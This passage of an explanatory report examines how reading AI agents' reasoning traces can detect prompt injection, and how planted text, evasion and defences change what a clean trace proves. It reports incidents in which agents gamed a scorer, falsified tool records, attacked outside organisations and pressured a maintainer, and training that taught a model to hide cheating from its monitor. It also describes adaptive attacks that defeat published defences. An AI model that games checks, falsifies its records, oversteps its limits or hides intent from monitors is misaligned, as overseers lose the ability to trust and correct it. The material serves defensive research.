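Monitors can also be too quick to flag misbehaviour. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues added, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, flag signs of misbehaviour in the responses. When Qwen3-14B was the monitored model, their measure of the monitor's oversensitivity was 54.7%, while their measure of answers that followed the cue and escaped the monitor was 2.28%.

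The 54.7% is the share of all responses that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of answers that the model kept despite the cue. It is easy to mistake for a false alarm rate, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor flagged answers that the model kept. Suppose a model keeps 50 of 100 answers and a monitor flags only the 50 that changed. The monitor has raised no false alarms, but the measure is still 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

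The study's other figures suggest that the monitor was oversensitive. The larger models switched to the cued answer about 20% of the time. The 2.28% is that rate multiplied by the share of responses the monitor didn't flag, so that share must have been only about 11%. If the monitor flagged roughly 89% of Qwen3-14B's responses, then in at least half of all responses the model kept its answer and the monitor flagged it anyway. The low escape rate is much less impressive for a monitor that flags almost everything.

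Yang and colleagues think the monitor reacted to particular phrases and overlooked what the model finally did. Suspicious wording is a poor guide because a model that resists a bad influence often has to discuss it first. The bill-paying agent might write that the invoice asks for a second transfer, wonder whether the user wanted it, and decide to pay only once. That run is safe, even though its trace contains many alarming phrases. A hijacked agent may write only that two payments are due. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, agents that obeyed and agents that resisted both discussed the planted text.

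Flagging the agent that resisted can still be useful, because the company learns that someone has tampered with an invoice. That is a reason to investigate the invoice, but not to block the correct payment.

A monitor can also accept bad reasoning because it is stated plainly. In one of the study's examples, a model wrote that it was relying on a misleading cue in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as reasonable.

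A monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on which model does the monitoring. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was the most oversensitive of the models they tried and GPT-5-nano the least sensitive. They then trained a small model to quote evidence and give a reason for each flag, and it achieved the best balance on six of the eight types of cue. Guan and colleagues also saw many false alarms in some of their tests, but report that false alarms haven't been a big obstacle when OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for deception.

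### Reading traces after an incident

After an agent has done something wrong, overseers also read its reasoning to find out what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning.

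The agents broke into a company's systems and looked through private data. Many of their tasks were impossible, and their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

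The agents had already found a way to produce the codes that proved success. They made much of this effort because they mistakenly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Their mistaken belief would have been hard to infer from the actions alone.

Reading the reasoning also exposed false entries in the record of actions. METR found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Agents had been testing ways to make the record show something other than what they had run. In one case, the recorded result didn't match the recorded command, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the test had worked. The agents tampered with the action log, which is normally the firmer evidence, and left their reasoning alone, apparently because they didn't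 expect the scorer to read their reasoning. Agents that expected someone to read it might have behaved differently.

The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. There were other gaps as well:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
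- Most transcripts had lost a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets.
- Some of the reasoning was so terse that the investigators weren't sure what it meant.
- The investigators couldn't determine why some agents thought that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to their own tasks.

The investigators also used the agents' message board, where more than 70,000 messages and files showed how agents had shared discoveries and assigned work to one another. They traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. For some technical details of the break-in, they relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew partly on the outside investigation, so the two accounts of the agents' behaviour aren't fully independent.

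Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice some of its mistakes for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. Even complete reasoning is of limited use if people have to rely on another model to read it, and that model may excuse what the agent did.

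### When the stated reason is wrong

UK AISI also had an incident that month, which was discovered without anyone reading the agents' reasoning. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

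The transfers showed that something was wrong, but not why the model had acted that way. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

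The trace therefore gave a reason for the model's actions, but it couldn't show whether the model had made an honest mistake or found a convenient excuse. A monitor that accepted the reason would have dismissed a real attack as part of a simulation. The researchers got evidence that wasn't in the original reasoning by asking the model directly.

People found plenty of evidence of both incidents once they looked. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. He points to another case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

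### When someone has shaped the reasoning

The agents' reasoning was largely their own in all these comparisons and incidents, and none of them measured how much a monitor gains from reading reasoning that an outsider has influenced. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor's score also depends on how well prepared the test's attacks are, and METR acknowledged that it hadn't pushed its agents to hide their extra jobs as well as they could.

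Attacks on the reasoning affect the evidence in the actions least. For example, the log still shows a transfer to an unfamiliar account, whatever the agent wrote. The reasoning is most useful for explaining why an agent acted, but that explanation is also what planted text can most easily change.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its action log may do worse than one that reads only the log. A believable explanation may lead it to allow a payment that it would otherwise have stopped. Guan and colleagues saw something similar when they monitored OpenAI's training runs. In a few cases, text in an agent's final response misled the monitor, although the agent had probably written that text to fool the model that graded its work.

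A good average score can also hide a weakness in one area, and an attacker who wants to steal money only needs the monitor to fail on payments. When OpenAI trained a model to avoid mentioning three topics in its reasoning, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop.

Reasoning that an outsider has shaped can still help a monitor if it doesn't match the agent's actions. In the earlier restaurant example, a monitor that reads only the reasoning sees a sensible choice of restaurant, and one that reads only the action log may mistake the e-mail to the attacker for part of the job. A monitor that compares the two can flag the e-mail because the reasoning included no plan to send it.

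## What protects the trace, and what works without it?

A monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with its actions can detect an attack only after planted text has reached the agent. Developers can intervene earlier by training the model to distinguish between its sources, or by changing and screening text before the agent reads it. If these defences work, they protect the trace as well as the user. Developers can also build the agent so that text from a stranger can't determine its actions, which helps even when the trace is worthless.

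### Training models to rank their sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions, with the developer above the user and the user above tool output. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on examples where instructions from different sources conflict, so that the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, put the user's request and outside data in separate fields and train the model to obey only the request. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses to the same poisoned input.

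Models trained this way do well on fixed sets of attacks, but they can do so without learning the ranking. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. When both were general-knowledge questions, an ordinary Llama 3 refused to answer the second 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the second 90% of the time and the first only 6%. Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the model had learned to treat text there as suspect.

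A poisoned invoice is usually the newest text in the bill-paying agent's context, so an agent with this habit would score very well in a test. It might also reject legitimate invoices, because they appear in the same place.

Separate filter programs, which screen text before a model reads it, are also too sensitive to particular words. One filter, ProtectAIv2, blocked 53.9% of a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". When Li and colleagues removed those words, it blocked 23.8%.

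The defended models also wrote shorter outputs on harmless questions. This is partly because refusals are short, but any lost reasoning leaves a monitor with less to read. The two models in the study, Llama 3 and Mistral, are old and fairly weak, so we can infer little from the figures about current commercial models. But the underlying problem, training examples that share an irrelevant feature, can affect a model of any size.

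Another approach marks the source of a text by adding a signal to the model's internal representation of every token, whereas role tags mark only where a passage begins and ends. The surrounding software supplies the signal, so an attacker can't type it into a web page. The model could still learn to rely on style and ignore the signal. Ye and colleagues suggest using their role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles.

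### Marking text from outside

Source marking, also called spotlighting, needs no training. Software wraps each tool output in labels that identify its source, and the system prompt can tell the model to treat labelled text as information only.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INFUSE* on agents that work through a command line. They chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Labels lowered the average success rate by 32.5 percentage points, and an explicit warning not to follow planted instructions lowered it by 43.9 points, to 14.3%. However, the warning's side effects on task completion varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score for completed tasks rose by 42.4 points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9.

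Labels also help some models much more than others. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) planted text in financial, legal and general documents and disguised it as expert commentary. Labels cut the attack success rate from 14.4% to 6.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but did not lower it on Llama 3.1 8B, where it went from 22.2% to 23.3%.

### When attackers adapt

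Both studies used attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. A real attacker can study a defence and keep revising the planted text until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks came from automated methods that learn from each failed attempt and from a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The table shows the best automated result against five of the defences.

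| Defence | How it works | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Labels text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

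Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Many of the new attacks made the attacker's goal look like a necessary part of the user's task, so reminding the model of that task does little to stop them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attackers saw the filter's score after each attempt. An attacker who e-mails a poisoned invoice to a company gets no such feedback, so these rates don't predict how often a single invoice would work. But attackers can practise on their own copy of an agent before they send anything. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold.

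### Rewording what the agent reads

Ye and colleagues found that rewording imitated reasoning makes it mostly ineffective. To use this as a defence, a developer would have to reword every web page, e-mail and file before the agent reads it, since they wouldn't know which ones contain an attack.

Pai tested rewording as a defence, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rewriting each document in neutral language. Attack success fell on all three models:

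- from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5
- from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B
- from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash

The models also completed more of their real tasks. Rewriting a document took one or two seconds and cost less than a cent.

Rewording did less well in other tests. On the command-line agents, it lowered attack success by 16.3 points on average, half as much as labels did, and slightly raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. The kind of attack may explain this, since commentary seems less authoritative when a model rewrites it neutrally, but an accurately reworded command is still a command. That doesn't account for the result in *PARSE* (2026), which also used disguised text and found labels better than rewording at both stopping attacks and preserving useful work.

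None of these tests included imitated reasoning, the attack that rewording should work best against. Rewording doesn't remove false facts. If the invoice gives the attacker's account number, an accurate rewording will keep it. Rewording might also introduce errors, such as a changed digit in an honest supplier's account number.

### Flagging text that doesn't match its tag

Ye and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, using a program to compare a passage's tag with the role that a probe detects inside the model. If a passage from a web page registered as the model's own reasoning, the program could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything.

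*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Operant AI, later tested an adapted version. It measured how strongly two open models registered outside text as system text, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model. This measure distinguished attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.71 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.77 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For attacks that the model obeyed, the AUC rose to 0.82 and 0.80. Another detector, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task, did better on those attacks, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

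These scores show that a mismatch carries some information, but Gupta and Tembey did not use it to block anything. They also looked for text that resembled system instructions, so using a mismatch to detect imitated reasoning is still only a proposal.

Harmless text could cause many false alarms, because text that sounds like a user registers as user text even under a tool tag. An ordinary customer e-mail would probably produce this mismatch between the tag and how the text registers. Fewer documents sound like a model's private reasoning, so checking only for that might be more practical.

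Developers can also train probes to recognise injections directly. Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). A probe takes little extra compute because it reuses numbers the model already computes, and it can send suspicious outputs to a slower, more careful check.

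However, the usual test for these probes is too easy. Kale and Vishwanath reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on it without looking at the model, using only seven simple statistics such as the position in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. They then trained probes using Dong and colleagues' method, which had produced the high scores reported earlier. In familiar applications, these probes flagged a median of 80% of harmless conversations that matched an attacked one except for the injection.

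Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to 17%. With a threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. They caught 82% in applications that were not in the training data. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who knew about the probes.

### Checking the trace against records

When planted text gets past these defences, the agent may write false claims in its trace. An overseer can check many of these claims against records that the outsider can't edit. For example, if a coding agent writes that all its tests pass, a program can rerun the tests.

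Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a monitor that logs the agent's actions, its written reasoning, and its exchanges with the outside world. The log sits in a separate environment where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. Simple rules select risky actions, and an auditing model reads the recent entries before each of these actions runs.

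Suppose the bill-paying agent has read an invoice containing imitated reasoning, which says that the user has approved a second transfer. A check of this kind could work as follows:

1. The agent writes that it will now make both approved payments, and calls the payment tool for the second one. A rule about payments pauses the call.
2. The auditor looks for the approval in the user's messages. The user asked the agent to pay the bill and never mentioned another transfer.
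3. The auditor searches the tool outputs for the second account number. It appears only in the invoice, beside the claim that the user has approved the transfer.
4. The auditor blocks the payment and reports the conflicting entries.

The trace helps here even though it is wrong, because it contains a claim that the records contradict. A false account number on the invoice could pass this check, because the trace would match it. Records are also little help in determining motives.

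On 149 recorded runs of office tasks, auditing every action caught 81.5% of the harmful runs, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. Auditing only the selected actions caught 72.8%, with a false alarm rate of 5.9%, and used less than a third as many tokens. These detection rates are generous because the auditing model's provider sometimes refused requests over harmful material in the trace, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, auditing only the selected actions might have caught as few as 55.6% of the harmful runs.

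The study doesn't show how much of this came from comparing the reasoning with the records, because the auditor always had both. To save space, the system also shortens ordinary tool outputs, such as web pages, before the auditor reads them, which could weaken the check against planted text. If it cut the planted passage from the invoice, the auditor could still see that the user never approved the transfer, but not where the claim came from.

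The check also depends on accurate records, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with them. In the July 2026 incident, agents tampered with some of their tool records. The bank's own list of transfers is safer evidence than a log produced by software the agent can reach. Simulated next actions and answers to follow-up questions can add evidence, but both come from a model that still has the poisoned invoice in its context.

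### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but no outside text, and the reader processes outside text but has no tools.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. With the invoice, CaMeL would work like this:

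1. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The planner writes a short program that opens the file, has the reader find the amount and the account number, and makes one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the invoice and labels the contents as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The reader goes through the invoice and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format. Both values keep the label.
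4. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter applies a policy. This is a rule in code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction in the invoice to make a second transfer has no effect, because the program contains only one payment. Imitated reasoning also fails, because even if it convinces the reader, the reader can only supply two values. The planner never reads the invoice, so an outsider can't use it to change the plan or the reasoning behind it.

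The outsider can still try to corrupt the values. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between attacks on an agent's control flow, which make it do a different task, and attacks on its data flow, which feed false content into the right task. Separating the planner from the reader stops the first kind, but false data can pass through the reader. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how often planted false data succeeded against different versions of CaMeL:

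| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Planner and reader, without policies | 25.0% |
| With normal policies | 23.1% |
| With strict policies | 0% |

The strict version also tracks indirect influence, as when a value from the invoice decides which branch of the program runs. Even a perfect tracking system needs suitable policies, though, and these are hard to write. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule for payments:

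$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

The rule forbids the agent from sending money when the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning that it comes from an untrusted source. $\mathbf{AG}$ means that the rule must hold at every step of every path the program could take.

It would stop a payment to an account number the attacker had put in the invoice, but it would also stop the bill-paying agent from paying any bill, because an honest supplier's account number comes from an invoice too. The company could ask the user to confirm each payment, or allow payments only to accounts it has paid before. Either is reasonable, but someone has to work out such exceptions for every tool.

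### What CaMeL costs

In the original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop can be much larger with other models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models. Attacks seldom succeeded against either defence, but agents completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of their tasks when not under attack, depending on the model and the defence.

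How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on whether the planner can know the steps in advance. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested only the split between planner and reader, using Llama 3.1 8B to summarise web pages. None of 210 attacks succeeded, and the agent still produced a good summary of nine out of ten clean pages. The plan for a summary is the same whatever the page contains. But if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, the planner can't write the steps without knowing what the e-mail says.

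CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only add instructions or filter text, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because writing a whole program takes longer than choosing the next tool.

CaMeLoT extends the design by checking the planner's program before any tool runs. It maps the paths the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can then revise the program. Finding the problem early avoids wasted tool calls. However, the check assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

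*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, where text planted in a database can spread from one agent to the next. According to the paper, the drop in completed tasks from using CaMeL is comparatively modest and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create CaMeL, did not include it among the 12 defences they attacked. CaMeL's main protection should withstand a persistent attacker better than those defences did, because no wording in the invoice can reach the planner. An attacker would have to find a gap in the policies or a fault in the software.

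### Keeping traces informative

CaMeL limits what outsiders can do, but its planner can misunderstand the user or have aims of its own, so a monitor still needs an informative trace. Developers can help most by not training models against what monitors see.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. At first a monitor could catch this easily, because the model wrote openly about its plans to cheat. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Under heavy training with this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

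A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The same could happen with planted instructions. Suppose a developer collects traces in which the bill-paying agent writes that it is making a transfer because the invoice says to, and trains the agent not to write this. The agent may learn to make the transfer without mentioning the invoice.

The developer can instead train the agent on whether the money went to the right account, and leave the reasoning ungraded. This reduces the pressure on the trace but doesn't eliminate it. The monitor's alarms can still stop payments and alert people to poisoned invoices, as long as they aren't used in training. Developers who train a model to resist injections can also test how well a monitor reads its traces before and after that training, which may shorten the traces.

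## What does a clean trace prove when an outsider may have shaped it?

Suppose a monitor finds nothing wrong in the bill-paying agent's trace, and the company has to decide whether to let the payment go through. How much the clean trace should reassure the company depends on how often a hijacked run would also produce one. That happens more often when outsiders can shape the trace, which makes a clean trace weaker evidence that the run wasn't hijacked.

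### A million runs

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose attackers hijack one run in 1,000, and the trace looks clean to the monitor in 5% of hijacked runs and 99% of sound ones. The monitor flags the rest. A million runs then divide up like this:

| | Hijacked runs | Sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trace | 50 | 989,010 |
| Flagged trace | 950 | 9,990 |

Of the 989,060 runs with a clean trace, 50 are hijacked, or about 1 in 20,000. Of the 10,940 flagged runs, 950 are hijacked, or about 8.7%.

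Now suppose attackers make 80% of hijacked runs look clean, while sound runs are flagged as often as before. Then 800 hijacked runs have clean traces and only 200 are flagged. The chance that a run with a clean trace was hijacked rises to about 1 in 1,240, and the share of flagged runs that are hijacked falls to about 2%.

The risk of a hijack is 1 in 1,000 before anyone reads the trace. A clean trace lowers it to about 1 in 20,000 in the first case, but only to about 1 in 1,250 in the second. A flag still raises it to about 1 in 50, so most flags are false alarms.

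The general rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{hijacked} \mid \text{trace})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{trace})} = \frac{P(\text{hijacked})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{hijacked})}{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{sound})}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence, and a value of 1 means the trace is uninformative. For a clean trace, the fraction rises from 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, to 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. For a flagged trace, it falls from 0.95/0.01, or 95, to 0.20/0.01, or 20.

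### Why an admission keeps its value

A monitor flags many traces for weak reasons, such as an odd phrase. An outright admission is much stronger evidence, for example when the agent writes that it is following an instruction in a file to send money to a stranger. Suppose half of the flagged hijacked runs contain an admission, and ten of the sound runs do too, perhaps because the agent misdescribed a legitimate payment. In the first case, 475 of the 485 runs with an admission are hijacked, or 98%. After the attackers improve, 100 of 110 are, or 91%.

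The attackers have made admissions rarer, but they haven't caused sound agents to write them. An admission is therefore still a reason for a company to stop a payment, but a clean trace is no longer a reason to approve one.

This asymmetry would disappear if attackers could make 99% of hijacked runs look clean. Hijacked and sound runs would then produce flags equally often, so a flag would be as uninformative as a clean trace. An admission would remain useful only if hijacked agents still wrote one more often than sound agents did.

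### Planted false alarms

The asymmetry also assumes that outsiders want traces to look clean. An outsider might instead plant text that makes a sound agent look guilty, to block a competitor's payments or to keep reviewers busy during a real attack. Suppose this raises the share of sound runs that the monitor flags from 1% to 5%:

| What the outsiders do | Risk left after a clean trace | Share of flagged runs that are hijacked |
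|---|---|---|
| Nothing to the traces | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7% |
| Make 80% of hijacked runs look clean | 1 in 1,240 | 2.0% |
| Make 5% of sound runs look guilty | 1 in 19,000 | 1.9% |
| Both | 1 in 1,190 | 0.4% |

Planting false alarms barely changes the value of a clean trace as evidence, but it reduces the value of a flag about as much as hiding most of the hijacks does.

Planting false alarms can also let hijacks through. If the company's reviewers have time to check 11,000 flagged runs, they can check every flag in the first case and find all 950 flagged hijacks. With false alarms planted, they face 50,900 flags and can expect to find about 205 hijacks by checking 11,000 at random. That is nearly the same number as when attackers hide 80% of the hijacks.

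Accidental false alarms suggest that causing one deliberately would not be hard. OpenAI found that monitors flagged some honest runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, on the coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, because the model had tried a cheat and then undone it. Even a failed injection can fill a trace with alarming phrases. These cases don't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

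The company still learns from a planted false alarm that someone has tampered with what the agent read. Reviewers can limit the damage by grouping alarms by source. If 40,000 alarms come from runs that opened files from the same supplier, one person can look at the files first. Grouping works less well if the outsider spreads the planted text across many senders.

An admission of theft needs the same check. An outsider's text, written in the style of the agent's reasoning, might lead a sound agent to write that it is stealing, just as it can lead a hijacked agent to write that the user approved a payment. If the money is going to the right account, the admission is a reason to examine the invoice and the agent, but it doesn't prove theft. The company can hold the payment for a few minutes while someone looks, but holding every payment for a day would cause the disruption the outsider wanted.

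### Access, complexity and independent evidence

The 5% and the 80% are averages over very different runs. If the agent has read only the user's request and records that outsiders can't edit, an outsider has had no chance to shape its trace, and a clean trace is as strong evidence as it was in the first calculation. A clean trace is much weaker evidence if the agent has just opened a file from an unknown supplier. Suppose attackers hijack 5% of such runs, and 80% of the hijacked runs have clean-looking traces. A clean trace then lowers the risk of a hijack only from 5% to 4.1%. The company knows which files the agent opened, so it can set a different rule for each kind of run.

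The more written reasoning a harmful task requires, the harder it is to keep out of the trace. METR's tests with complicated hints and OpenAI's tests with long mathematics problems both support this. A clean trace is therefore better evidence that the agent didn't plan an elaborate fraud than that it didn't make one bad transfer. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, more complex harmful tasks can stay out of the trace.

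Julian Schulz (2025) built this distinction into a proposal for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Schulz's version, the developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without its trace, and then that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability the trace adds. The second step could fail if models reasoned in internal states instead of text, or if their text stopped meaning what it appears to mean. Schulz says the latter could happen if the language drifted gradually, if models deliberately used hidden codes, or if they reasoned in concepts foreign to people.

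The argument fails at the first part for the bill-paying agent, because an agent can make a bad transfer without writing out any reasoning. The company has to prevent that harm some other way, for example by limiting payments to new accounts. The argument might succeed for a fraud that required searching through a mailbox, but the developer would have to test the monitor on traces influenced by planted text.

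Other evidence helps most when it fails for different reasons than the trace does. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of hijacked runs. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only 0.25%, or two or three of the 1,000 hijacks in the example. If the same planted text gets past both, they miss the same 50. Two AI monitors that read the same trace are likely to be closer to this second case. A check against the bank's own list of past payments is more independent, because the outsider can't write in that list.

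Actions are also fairly independent of the trace, but they don't reveal every kind of harm. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to flag many highly destructive ones, but not to tell whether a model did badly on a safety test on purpose. The trace may be the main evidence for that kind of harm, so losing confidence in clean traces matters more there.

### Greenblatt and Pachocki on GPT-6 Astra

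When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers argued publicly about how much reassurance developers could still take from traces. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote on X that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the wider debate by saying he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both helped write the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

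Greenblatt's case drew on the Hugging Face attack, whose investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Those agents had falsified some of their tool records. Greenblatt argued that if they had been able to reason at length internally, they could have built an elaborate false account of events without revealing it in their traces. He accepted that Astra's reported looping seemed limited and that the model still depended to some degree on written reasoning. He was more worried that developers would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in internal states. He made these arguments after an early reading of the news reports, before he had seen the system card.

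Pachocki answered that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If rival companies wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might do the same. But a few days later, in the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring traces was "progressively diminishing". He blamed models' growing ability to control their reasoning and to do without it, and the way they now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

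Pachocki still thinks developers may be able to reverse some of this, partly by training monitors that read a model's activations as well as its text. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, and argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The two men disagree more about the trend's cause, and about how alarming the architecture is, than about the trend itself. Pachocki's explanation is less comforting in one respect, because gains in capability are harder to give up than loops. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that he told journalists monitoring would keep getting harder. Neither man was writing mainly about outsiders, but in the calculation above, either cause raises the share of hijacked runs that look clean, even if the attackers learn nothing new.

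Mixing reasoning with messages matters most for planted text, because an agent that reasons while exchanging messages with strangers gives them more chances to influence what it writes.

### Monitoring in safety cases

In response to its own results, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It didn't say where the limit was or how it would measure it, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

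The company presents alignment, meaning that the model itself tries to do the right thing, as its main protection. It treats monitoring as an additional layer and a way to see misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the trace.

The two layers are harder to separate than this suggests, because monitors also supply evidence about alignment. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved in 100 runs, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's and 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would also halve. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests that check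 what the model does, so missed misbehaviour need not be the explanation. On 9 September it added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of monitoring.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but the company calls that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes the same rigour hard to achieve. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and incident investigation.

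By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. Such a system can reasonably use a clean trace as evidence, since a sandbox or a block on certain actions may still stop a hijack that the monitor misses. But it would be a mistake to assume that the monitor succeeds against planted text as often as it does in ordinary tests.

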